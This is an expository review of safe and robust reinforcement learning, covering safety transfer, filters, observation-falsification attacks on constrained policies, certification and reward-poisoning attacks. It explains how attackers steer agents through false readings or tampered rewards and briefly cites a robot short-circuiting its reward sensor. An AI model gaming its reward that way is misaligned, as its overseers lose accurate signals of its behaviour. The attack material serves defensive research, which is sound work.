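A policy that is safe in the simulator may be unsafe on a heavier robot or a smoother floor. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) proves when safety carries over to the target environment. In this method, a guide agent learns to move around safely in a simulator, then protects a student agent while the student learns the actual task in the target environment.

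The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The guide has the same actions available in both environments.
- A known mapping converts each state of the target environment into a state of the simulator. It may discard information about the task, such as the location of a goal, but nothing that affects the expected safety cost.
- The possible dynamics of the target environment differ from one another by a limited amount.

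Suppose the cost limit in the simulator is at least as strict as in the target environment. Then there is a distance δ such that any policy that stays within the limit under all dynamics up to δ away from the simulator's is also safe in every possible target environment.

The proof sets δ to the largest difference between the simulator and any possible target, with irrelevant information removed. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator has q = 0.02 and the real floor could have any q up to 0.2. The guide then has to be safe for every q up to 0.2, and the designers need to know that limit to train it. Zubia and colleagues assume that the designers don't know the possible dynamics during training, so the theorem shows that a suitable δ exists but doesn't give its value. It also doesn't guarantee that a policy exists that is safe across the whole range.

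In practice, they disturb the guide's actions during training and hope that this covers enough variation. They tested guides on simulated robots with 0.5 to 1.5 times the original mass and friction. In an environment with one hazard and a cost limit of 5, the worst expected cost fell from 805 to 3.2 when random noise made up 29% of each action. In a more crowded environment with a limit of 25, it rose from 537 to 859 with the same amount of noise. With a learned adversary of the same strength instead of noise, the worst expected cost was 38.5 in the first environment and 700 in the second. These figures come from a single batch of guides, so they can't show which level of noise is best, but they do show that training with disturbances doesn't reliably produce a safe guide.

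A guide that is safe on its own can still protect a student poorly. The student acts alone until it first incurs a cost in an episode, and then the guide takes over. A guide that has learned to do nothing is safe by itself but can't lead a student out of danger. In a hard test with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a student with a robust guide was safe almost from the start. Another guide coped well with changed physics when acting alone but protected its student very badly in the worst conditions. The theorem covers only the guide's own behaviour, so it doesn't rule out such failures.

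### Measuring the mismatch on the spot

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) let the robot estimate how far reality departs from its model. Their filter prevents collisions in places the robot has never seen, and works with walking controllers it wasn't designed for. The model has just three variables, two for the robot's position on the floor and one for its heading, so a computer can solve the game against the worst disturbance on a grid, without a learned opponent.

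They did this for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, each with its own bound on the disturbance. A neural network then learned to predict the solutions from the robot's state, the bound and a laser rangefinder scan. On the real robot, the program compares two seconds of recent movement with the model's predictions and sets the bound to match the errors. A slippery floor produces large errors, so the filter intervenes earlier.

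Lin and colleagues tested five controllers on a real quadruped, with ten runs each through a small maze. The robot collided in 31 of the 50 runs without the filter and in one with it. When they put an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle, the robot collided in 48 of 50 runs without the filter and in nine with it.

They say collisions still happen because the real disturbance can exceed the estimated bound, the estimate takes time to adjust, and the network makes mistakes. The robot can travel 4 m in two seconds at the 2 m/s that the model allows. Someone who pours oil right in front of an obstacle can exploit the delay in the estimate.

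### Whether the opponent is strong enough

Surviving a learned adversary is evidence of safety but does not prove it, because a real attacker may find a push that the artificial one never tried. If a robot completed 1,000 episodes without falling, this would show with 95% confidence only that this adversary topples it in less than about 0.3% of episodes.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a controller had to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there while an adversary applied a torque. Controllers trained with a standard method won 80% of games against the adversaries from their own training but only 61% against those from MAGICS, so testing them only against their own adversaries would have overestimated how well they resist attack.

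A weak adversary also makes the filter too permissive. The filter should use the smallest margin over all possible pushes, so it can overestimate the margin if the adversary doesn't find the worst push. If the learned adversary finds a push that leaves a 4 cm margin but misses one that would make the robot fall, the filter approves the command.

Oh and colleagues reply to part of this objection with additional training. During the main training, the adversary learns to exploit the fallback policy, but at run time the filter has to judge commands from a different policy. They therefore freeze the critic and continue to train a copy of the adversary against many kinds of controller, so that it should learn a harmful reply to almost any command. However, the adversary still learns to minimise the critic's estimate, so training does not encourage it to use a push that the critic wrongly rates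 as harmless.

Wu and colleagues tested their robot against opponents not used in training, including a person whose tactics it had never encountered. These tests are more informative than further games against the training adversary, and they show that the filter has weaknesses, since three of the robot's 20 rounds were unsafe. Wang and colleagues cite their convergence theorem, which addresses unstable training but not an adversary that has settled on the wrong kind of attack.

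Another reply is to check the finished networks statistically. Oh and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues already use to correct their network. Using ten million test samples, Lin and colleagues found that subtracting 0.49 m from the predicted margin leaves it too high in at most 1% of cases. The correction makes the robot keep about half a metre of extra distance, and in narrow corridors they had to switch it off so that the robot could move at all. The 1% figure applies to randomly generated situations like those in the test data, so it may not hold against an opponent who can influence where the robot goes and look for situations in which the network is wrong.

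## False sensor readings against policies trained to be safe

Most of the methods described so far, including mentors, shields and safety filters, can fail if an attacker falsifies the agent's sensor readings. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that agents trained to respect a safety limit are especially vulnerable to this, because good training pushes them right up to the limit.

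These attacks begin after training, when the agent's policy no longer changes. The experiments therefore test whether a finished policy stays safe, not whether the agent explored safely during training. The attacker falsifies the sensor readings without changing the true state, whereas pushing a robot would change the state itself.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Liu and colleagues trained their agents with the Lagrangian method, the widely used approach in which the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost while the algorithm keeps adjusting λ. Formally, it looks for

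min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

λ tends to overshoot as it is adjusted. With q = 0.2, the delivery robot passes the stairs on every trip if λ is slightly below 20 and never passes them if λ is slightly above 20. Liu and colleagues used a version that dampens these swings by also accounting for how far the cost currently is from the limit and how fast it is changing. With suitable step sizes, the method converges to a solution that small changes cannot improve.

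### Why the best policy has no margin

Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best policy within the limit. With q = 0.2 and a limit of 5%, the delivery robot does best within the limit by taking the short route on a quarter of its trips, earning an average of 7 per trip. To earn more, it has to take the short route more often, and then it falls on more than 5% of trips. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one.

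When tempting policies exist, the best allowed policy uses its whole safety allowance. Suppose the robot takes the short route on only 15% of trips, so that it falls on 3% of them and earns 6.6. If it instead took the short route automatically with a probability of about 12% before each trip, and otherwise followed its original policy, it would fall on 5% of trips and earn 7. The same change improves any policy with allowance to spare.

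A perfectly trained agent therefore has no room for error, and anything that raises its expected cost breaks the limit.

### More reward and more harm

Suppose an attacker can shift every sensor reading by up to some amount ε. The robot then acts as if it had true readings but followed a different policy, whatever rule the attacker uses. If that policy is tempting, meaning it earns more than the best allowed one, it must break the safety limit, because otherwise it would itself be the best allowed policy. An attacker can therefore make an optimally trained agent unsafe by making it earn more. For example, if false readings lead the delivery robot to take the short route on 40% of its trips, it falls on 8% of trips, but an owner who watches only the earnings sees them rise from 7 to 7.6 per trip.

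Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning tried to reduce the reward, which may do little harm. If false readings keep a robot in the corridor, it earns no reward, but it also never falls down the stairs. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the similar example of a car that merely arrives late. They also show that agents are still vulnerable when their designers write the task and the safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements over time.

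Liu and colleagues tested one attack designed to maximize reward and one designed to maximize cost. Both need access to the trained policy and its critics, the networks that estimate future reward and cost. In the Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost if it crosses them or exceeds a speed limit. In Car-Circle, it earns reward for driving in a circle that is wider than the safe region. The attacks could change each number in the car's observation by up to 0.05.

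The table gives the results for the maximum-reward attack. The adversarially trained car had practised against the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | Training | Reward without attack | Cost without attack | Reward under attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | Ordinary | 561 | 0.16 | 625 | 184 |
| Car-Run | With random noise | 557 | 0 | 583 | 184 |
| Car-Run | Adversarial | 506 | 0 | 549 | 0.02 |
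| Car-Circle | Ordinary | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 |
| Car-Circle | With random noise | 430 | 0.06 | 313 | 95 |
| Car-Circle | Adversarial | 270 | 0 | 248 | 9 |

In Car-Run, the attack made an almost perfectly safe car break the rules for most of the episode, while raising its reward by 11%. The maximum-cost attack had nearly the same effect. An older attack, which changes the agent's actions as much as possible, lowered rewards but often failed to raise costs, probably because the slower agents stayed away from danger.

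The maximum-reward attack raised the reward in only four of the six tasks. In Car-Circle the reward fell by a third, and in a similar task with a drone it fell from 707 to 122, a drop any owner would notice. The theorem applies only if the attack raises the reward. The attack can fail to do so because it chooses each false reading as if all later readings would be true, even when every reading is false.

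### A bound 200 times too high

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the cost under attack. Let L measure how sharply the policy reacts to its observations, so that shifting a reading by ε changes the action probabilities by at most Lε. Let C be the maximum cost per step, and p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The expected discounted cost under attack is then at most

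d + 2LεC × (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) × (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first bracket is 2,080 and the second is between 99 and 100. Leaving aside the threshold d, the bound is about 20,600. The discounted cost can never exceed 100 here, so the bound is about 200 times the largest possible cost. It falls below 100 only if Lε is less than about 0.0025, a twentieth of the value assumed here.

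The bound is so loose because it assumes that any change of action may lead to the worst possible future, and it adds up such changes over the whole episode, so it grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ)³. Liu and colleagues call it tight because it shrinks to d when L or ε is zero, but this doesn't make it informative for realistic attacks. The bound does indicate that it helps if a policy reacts smoothly to its observations and stays away from unsafe states.

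Bounds on lost reward have the same weakness. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) corrected the constant in a widely used bound, which raises the bound by 1% when γ is 0.99. At that γ, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and false readings change the action probabilities by five percentage points on average, the corrected bound allows a loss of 1,000, although the largest possible loss is 200.

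### Practising against false readings

Liu and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence, in which the attack is active while the agent learns. The Lagrangian method works as before, except that the agent acts on false readings and must still keep its cost below the limit. The errors in the readings start small and grow during training, because a strong attack at the beginning could prevent the agent from exploring.

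If a policy stays within the limit under the most harmful attack of size ε, it also does so under every other attack of that size. But the most harmful attack is difficult to find, so training approximates it using the agent's own critics.

In Car-Run, this defence reduced the cost under both attacks to almost zero, and the reward without an attack fell by 10%, from 561 to 506. In Car-Circle, the reward without an attack fell by 40%, from 447 to 270, and some cost remained. Training with random noise gave no protection in either task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because the program has to generate attacks throughout data collection, and that it may be unstable in complex tasks.

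A rival approach, regularisation, adds a penalty to the training objective if the policy responds differently to true and false readings. In Liu and colleagues' tests, regularisation kept the reward high but often failed to keep the agent safe. In Car-Circle, for example, one regularised policy had a cost of 126 under the maximum-cost attack, compared with 39 for a policy trained in the ordinary way.

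### An attacker who has only recordings

Keeping the policy and its critics secret isn't enough to prevent these attacks, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Their attacker has recordings of 20 episodes in which a controller performs its task safely, and a simulator of the same task. While the controller is running, the attacker can read and slightly alter its observations, but has no access to its networks and cannot test false readings on it beforehand. The attacker uses the recordings to learn which situations a safe controller avoids, then steers the victim towards them.

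Fan and colleagues tested five simulated tasks with three attack sizes each. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the new attack caused more cost than random false readings, the only other attacks in the main comparison that needed as little access. In seven of those 12, it also caused more cost than either of Liu and colleagues' attacks, which use the victim's critics. With the largest false readings, the average cost of a 300-step episode in Car-Run rose from 0.1 to 257. As in the earlier experiments, the cost could rise sharply while the reward fell little. In a driving simulator, the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while the reward fell by 4%.

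Total cost per episode can also be misleading. In the Drone-Circle task, stronger attacks raised the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Past a certain attack size, the total cost therefore fell even though the attack had become more dangerous.

Keeping the recordings secret may not help either. Attacks that used recordings of a different safe controller for the same task were typically just as harmful. Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings weakened the attack in one task but made it up to 25 times as harmful in another.

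Fan and colleagues also tried the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, in none of five runs with random false readings of the same size, and in none of 20 runs without interference. The attack altered the compressed description of the camera image inside the robot's software, so an attacker would first have to break into that software. Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera from outside.

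They then tested the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and the results reversed the earlier ranking of the two defences. In Car-Circle, the new attack caused a cost of 97 with ordinary training and about 66 after adversarial training, but only 0.8 with the best regularised policy. In Drone-Run, the adversarially trained policies did worse than the undefended one. Regularisation did better there, but it reduced the reward without an attack to 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy.

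These false readings could be as large as 0.1, whereas Liu and colleagues had trained their policies for 0.05 or 0.025. The comparison therefore shows how little protection can remain when an attacker exceeds the limit the designers assumed, but it doesn't refute their results at the smaller sizes.

A larger safety margin helped in one case. In Car-Run, some cars trained with another constrained method drove more slowly than the Lagrangian one and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no violations when the sensor readings were off by up to 0.1. At 0.2, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. This fits Liu and colleagues' theory, since the slower cars had not used all of their allowed cost.

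### Readings that drift

The attacks described so far can choose each false reading independently, so the apparent distance to a wall can jump between readings. Real sensor faults are often more gradual. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which each error must be close to the previous one, with the permitted change growing with the size of past errors. For example, if the permitted change starts at 1 cm and grows by a tenth of each error, successive errors in a distance reading can be 1, 2.1, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.2 cm.

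An attacker who must follow this extra rule can do no more harm than one who may choose any error of the same maximum size. A policy that was safe against all errors up to ε would therefore also be safe against drifting errors within that limit. The difference between the two attackers still matters because adversarial training prepares an agent mainly for the attack it trained against.

TCRL avoids training against a particular attacker. It first calculates which actions the policy could take in each state if someone falsified the reading by up to ε, then estimates the worst-case cost

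Q(s, a) = E[c + γ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′)],

where c is the immediate cost, s′ is the next state and Ω(s′) is the set of actions that a false reading could cause there. The Lagrangian method then keeps this worst-case cost below the limit instead of the ordinary expected cost. Two further constraints make rewards less predictable over time, so that an attacker who watches them learns less about the agent.

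Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces the cost under drifting attacks "by up to 190.77 times". This figure compares a cost of 0.18 in Car-Run with a cost of 34.52 after training with random noise, which was already known to give little protection. The more useful comparison is with Liu and colleagues' adversarial training:

| Task | Drifting attack: adversarial training | Drifting attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: adversarial training | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL |
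|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL had lower costs under the drifting attack, by a wide margin in the two tasks with a ball-shaped robot. Under the maximum-cost attack, adversarial training did better in all four tasks.

The drifting attack seems to have been weak against TCRL. It is designed to lower the agent's reward and raise its cost, with more emphasis on the reward. Yet TCRL's reward was higher under this attack than without it in every task, and in Car-Run it rose from 760 to 900 while the cost hardly changed. The attack therefore did worse on its own objective than leaving the readings unaltered would have. The low costs in the table show that TCRL withstands this attack, but they may be far from the worst case.

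An attacker can also save false readings for the moments when they matter most, such as just before a car has to brake. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a driving agent against an adversary that can interfere only a limited number of times per episode and learns when to do so. Because such attacks are rare, the training program stores them separately and replays them more often than they occur. In simulated traffic, the trained agent collided in 3.67% of drives under attack, 46% fewer than with earlier defences.

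### Several agents with a shared limit

When several robots work together, the safety of each depends on the others. Suppose two delivery robots pass on a narrow landing beside the stairs. If a false reading makes one drift towards the other, the second can move aside if it has room.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who falsifies the observations of some members of a team and takes into account how the rest will compensate. They prove that in a single step, the attack raises the expected cost by at most

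2m²εLc × (p + γ/(1 − γ)),

where m is the number of compromised agents, c is the largest influence that one agent can have on the cost, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. Doubling the false readings doubles this bound, whereas doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples it. The bound for a whole episode contains a further term that grows with m³ε².

This is an upper bound, so the actual harm can grow more slowly, as it did in the experiments. In one task, six agents jointly controlled simulated robot hands. For a team trained with one Lagrangian method, the cost rose from 0 to 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. For a second team, whose normal cost was 66, the attack added about 40, 60 and 64. Quadratic growth would have made the added cost nine times as large with three compromised agents as with one.

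The attack again did not reduce the reward. The first team earned 627 with three compromised agents, compared with 619 normally. The new attack raised this team's cost above the 18.6 reached under Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack, but the cost under each attack varied by more than 9 between episodes.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole team's state and has access to its policies and critics. Their attack takes about 0.6 seconds to compute per step, which would be far too slow against a robot that updates its commands 50 times a second. As a defence, they suggest comparing the critic's predicted safety cost with the actual cost. Monitoring the reward alone would miss the attack, but this comparison would reveal a team whose members keep almost colliding when the critic predicts no danger. The defence requires cost measurements that the attacker cannot falsify.

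### Proving that no false reading causes a crash

Experiments cannot rule out that an untried attack would succeed. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) calculates a bound on the error in sensor readings. If the error does not exceed this bound, no attack can make the agent unsafe within a certain number of steps.

Wu and colleagues' agent drives a car using camera-like images. Safety depends on the vehicles' positions, and no simple rule can express it in terms of pixels. They therefore divide the policy into two networks. The first estimates the positions from the image, and the second chooses an action based on these estimates. Training the first network requires the true positions. A simulator provides them automatically, but on a real road somebody would have to record and label them. Once in use, the car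 needs only the images.

For a given ε, the certification works as follows:

1. Start from a known state and calculate every estimate that the first network could produce if an attacker changed each pixel by up to ε.
2. Calculate every action that the second network could choose for these estimates.
3. Simulate each of these actions to find the true states it leads to, and repeat the procedure from there.
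4. If no sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, certify ε and try a larger value.

Suppose the delivery robot is 80 cm from the stairs and a false image can shift its estimate of the distance by up to 30 cm. The estimate may then be anywhere from 50 cm to 110 cm. If the robot stops when the estimate is below 60 cm and otherwise drives on, the attacker can cause either action, so the certification has to check both. If the attacker can shift the estimate by only 10 cm, the robot will drive on, and one simulation is enough for this step.

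The program simulates what each wrong action would lead to, so its results are much more precise than those of a general formula like Liu and colleagues' bound, which assumes the worst. The computation also stays manageable as long as false readings rarely change the action. Five actions over 15 steps allow about 30 billion sequences, but the program seldom reached its cap of 500 simulated situations.

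Wu and colleagues tested horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps on three simulated roads, and trained the defended cars against changes of up to 3/255 of a pixel's range. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced policies with meaningful certificates. The most consistent results came from training the whole policy against false images and also training the first network to estimate positions correctly from them.

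Each certificate holds for one starting state and a few steps. The program must also simulate the result of any action in any state, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A driver who brakes unexpectedly, or a patch of oil on the road, could cause a crash that the certificate doesn't cover. Like the other defences, the certificate offers no protection once the false readings exceed ε.

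### What robust training can damage

Before using the robot, an owner can measure how much adversarial training and regularisation reduce the reward, but these methods may also have drawbacks that are harder to see. Ezgi Korkmaz reported in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) that adversarially trained policies performed worse than ordinary ones under natural changes in their environment, even though they resisted tiny, deliberate changes to their observations.

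*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) examines how such training affects an agent's value function, its estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. These methods add a penalty that is high if a slightly altered observation could make another action look better than the best one. A network can lower this penalty by exaggerating how much better the best action is than the second best.

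The proof uses an environment with two states and three actions. Suppose the true values of the actions in one state are 1, 0.45 and 0.5. If the network increases the first two values by 10% and reduces the third by 10%, the values become 1.1, 0.495 and 0.45. The gap between the best and second-best actions grows from 0.5 to about 0.6, which lowers the penalty by more than it increases the prediction error. The wrong values therefore score better in training than the correct ones. The agent still takes the right action, but it overestimates that action's value and ranks the other two in the wrong order.

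Korkmaz found the same effects in video games with three robust training methods. In one test, agents had to take their second-ranked action on some moves. In RoadRunner, this did relatively little harm to an agent with ordinary training, but an agent trained with a robust method called RADIAL lost a large part of its score. The RADIAL agent was also worse at identifying the most harmful action.

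These agents had no safety limit, so the results don't directly show that robust training worsens a constrained agent's estimates of safety cost. The results could still matter for safety, because when a shield blocks an agent's preferred action, the agent has to choose among the others. If it ranks those badly, it may lose much of its reward whenever the shield intervenes, even if every action the shield permits is safe.

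No one seems to have published a reply to Korkmaz's paper so far. Later in the same year, Andam and colleagues still recommend regularisation but propose a different way to set its strength. Designers specify the lowest reward they will accept under the worst attack, and the algorithm raises the weight on robustness while the agent's reward is below this level and lowers it afterwards. This is the Lagrangian method again, with robustness in place of the safety limit. It could prevent designers from adding more robustness than they need, but it doesn't keep the agent's ranking of the other actions accurate.

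## Tampering with the feedback an agent learns from

Robust training protects a finished policy against false readings, but an attacker who controls an agent's feedback while it is still learning can influence what it learns. In 2016, for example, a group of Twitter users deliberately taught the chatbot Tay to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. The damage can outlast the attack. A robot that has learned from an edited trip log, for instance, keeps taking the wrong route.

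Some attackers don't need access to the agent's own training. When robots in a fleet pool what they have learned, an attacker can exploit the step that combines their updates, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes in its survey of earlier work. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers agents that adapt to a new task from a record of their recent actions and rewards. The attacker falsifies a fixed share of the rewards these agents observe.

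### How large the false rewards must be

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. The attacker sees the whole table and can change each reward by up to Δ. The attacker tries to make the agent adopt a particular policy in certain target states.

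A false reward also affects the estimates for earlier steps, so the errors can add up to Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually stay within this distance of the correct values. Let G be the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, in the state where this difference is smallest. If

Δ < (1 − γ)G/2,

the errors are too small to reverse the order of the two actions, and the agent eventually learns the best policy whatever the attacker does.

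The attack is certain to be feasible if

Δ > (1 + γ)G′/2,

where G′ is the largest difference in value that the attacker has to reverse. Their example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move costs 0.1, reaching the goal earns 1, and γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall at the left-hand end. The agent is safe from this attack if Δ is below 0.0069, and the attack is feasible if Δ is above 0.132. In this example the thresholds differ by a factor of 19, and with γ = 0.99 the same formulas would make it 199. In the experiments, attacks already succeeded at Δ = 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than it needs to be.

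For the delivery robot, the thresholds are the same if each trip is a separate episode with a single decision. With q = 0.1 and repairs that cost 60 per fall, the short route earns 4 on average and the long route 6. To make the short route look better, an attacker must change each reward by more than 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions earn very different amounts. If each fall reduced the robot's reward by 100, the short route would earn 0 on average, and the attacker would have to change each reward by more than 3.

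The lower threshold protects only what the agent eventually learns and doesn't limit the harm the agent does before then. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is impossible for a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft and can't get out.

### Watching the agent learn

A non-adaptive attacker replaces the true rewards with a fixed set of false ones. The agent must then reach every relevant state by random exploration, which can take time exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker watches the agent's table of learned values and uses false rewards to lead it to one target state at a time, starting with the farthest. Once the agent prefers the attacker's chosen action in that state, the attacker moves on to the next one without disturbing what the agent has already learned.

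In the five-state example, under a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2, the agent's policy differed from the attacker's target policy on about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with Δ = 1 reduced this to about 30 steps, and refining the attack with reinforcement learning reduced it to 13. Larger false rewards helped the non-adaptive attacks only slightly. But at Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

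Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid-like environments the number of steps an adaptive attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. This result holds only if the false rewards are large and there are very few target states. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the main term of their bound by 20.

### Why efficient learners are cheap to steer

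Many agents know the range of possible rewards, so an attacker can't report rewards outside it. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this limits what an attacker can do by changing only rewards or only actions. They assume that the attacker interferes only when the agent departs from the policy the attacker wants it to learn. Otherwise, the total amount of tampering would keep growing at the same rate even after the agent had learned that policy.

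Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to the other one, and an episode lasts two steps. Staying earns 0.25 in room 1 and 0.6 in room 2, moving earns 1, and all rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the robot always to stay. A robot that starts in room 1 and stays twice earns 0.5. If the attacker changes only rewards, it can reduce the reward for moving to zero, but the robot still earns 0.6 by moving and then staying, so moving remains the better choice. If the attacker changes only actions and turns every move into a stay, the robot earns 0.5 whatever it chooses and has no reason to prefer staying.

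An attacker who controls both rewards and actions can always succeed. Whenever the agent chooses an action other than the target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of zero. Malware in the delivery robot could drive it past the stairs each time the robot chose the long route, and record a reward of zero. The attacker needs to know only the target policy, not how the environment works.

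The better the agent learns, the less often the attacker has to interfere. The agent receives the same feedback as it would in an ordinary environment where the target policy is the best one. Each departure from that policy adds at least μ to its regret, where μ is the smallest average reward for a target action. If the agent's regret over T episodes is of order √T, it can depart from the policy only about √T/μ times, and the attacker has to interfere only that often. With a million episodes and μ = 0.5, that is about 2,000 interventions, ignoring constants and the length of the episodes.

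The same reasoning applies to any agent with sublinear regret, so an agent can force the attacker to interfere more often only by learning less efficiently. Suppose an agent with two actions never stopped choosing at random on a tenth of its steps. It would depart from the target policy on 5% of steps, so the attacker would have to interfere 50,000 times in a million steps. But the agent would still choose the attacker's action on the other 95%.

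If rewards have no known limits, the attacker can succeed by altering rewards alone, because a large enough false penalty can make any other action look worse than the target. Rangi and colleagues show that the total tampering required is also of order √T. Rejecting rewards outside a known range would therefore be a useful precaution, although it doesn't stop an attacker who alters both rewards and actions.

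### Environments that are hard to poison

Whether false rewards alone are enough also depends on the environment. *When Can You Poison Rewards* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The test is whether there is a false reward function that fits the linear model, agrees with the true rewards whenever the agent follows the target policy, and makes every other action look worse. If there is, the attacker can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, the tampering needed grows in proportion to T, even against a standard algorithm with no defences.

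Suppose a robot's reward is an unknown number θ times its speed, and an attacker wants it to drive at half speed. To limit the tampering, the attacker leaves the rewards for half speed unchanged. But the robot can work out θ from those rewards and infer that full speed earns twice as much. The attacker would therefore have to falsify the reward even when the robot drives at half speed.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to more complex environments by learning approximate linear models of them. Environments classed as vulnerable were much easier to poison than those classed as robust. The theorem covers only the linear models, so it gives no guarantee for the original environments.

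An attacker without access to rewards may still be able to influence them through another agent. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, such as taking the left or right side of a corridor. The learner earns 1 if it picks the same side as a second robot, 0 if it picks the other, and r if it waits. If the second robot always goes left, the learner does best by going left too. If the attacker makes the second robot choose at random, picking a side earns only 0.5 on average, so the learner waits if r is above 0.5. If r is lower, no behaviour of the second robot can make waiting the best choice. In general, deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard.

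### Checking rewards from elsewhere

Rewards can also be wrong without an attacker. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so the sensor always records the maximum reward. In their model, the corrupt-reward MDP, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that determines the reward the agent observes. They calculate regret using only the true reward.

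If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum. The robot might suspect that the reward it observes in the shower is false, but as far as it knows, the false one could be the reward for baking cakes. Knowing that only a few states are corrupt doesn't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with as few as two potentially corrupt states, and no traps, where a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward still has nearly the maximum worst-case regret. The agent pursues the observed reward that seems most likely to be genuine, which in the worst case comes from a corrupt state.

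The agent needs information about a state's reward that doesn't come from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can then learn the true rewards if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- It can learn about the state's reward from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built it.
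- It can learn about the state's reward from more than 2q states, so that the honest reports outnumber the false ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies neither condition, because the agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state. Learning from a person's actions may also fail, since those actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Careful human evaluations made in a safe place can work, and so can stories that describe many different situations. An attacker can still defeat the majority vote by corrupting more than q states.

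Where such feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. In a test on a grid with one corrupt square, a Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.009. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs. The method works best when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. It also requires the agent to visit every state before it chooses, so it cannot be used where there are traps.

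### Working back from the false rewards

If an attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary, an agent can infer something about the true rewards from the false ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) base a defence on this in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that causes its target policy to outperform every other policy by a margin ε. The agent works out which true rewards such an attacker could have changed into the ones it sees, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

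For the delivery robot, the true average rewards are 4 for the short route and 6 for the long one. To put the short route ahead by 0.1, the attacker raises the short route's reward to 5.05 and lowers the long route's to 4.95. A robot that knows the attacker's margin is 0.1 can tell that this gap may come from tampering. The true rewards could be 5.05 − α and 4.95 + α for any α ≥ 0, so the robot protects itself by choosing each route half the time. It then earns 5 on average whatever α is, compared with 4 if it trusted the false rewards.

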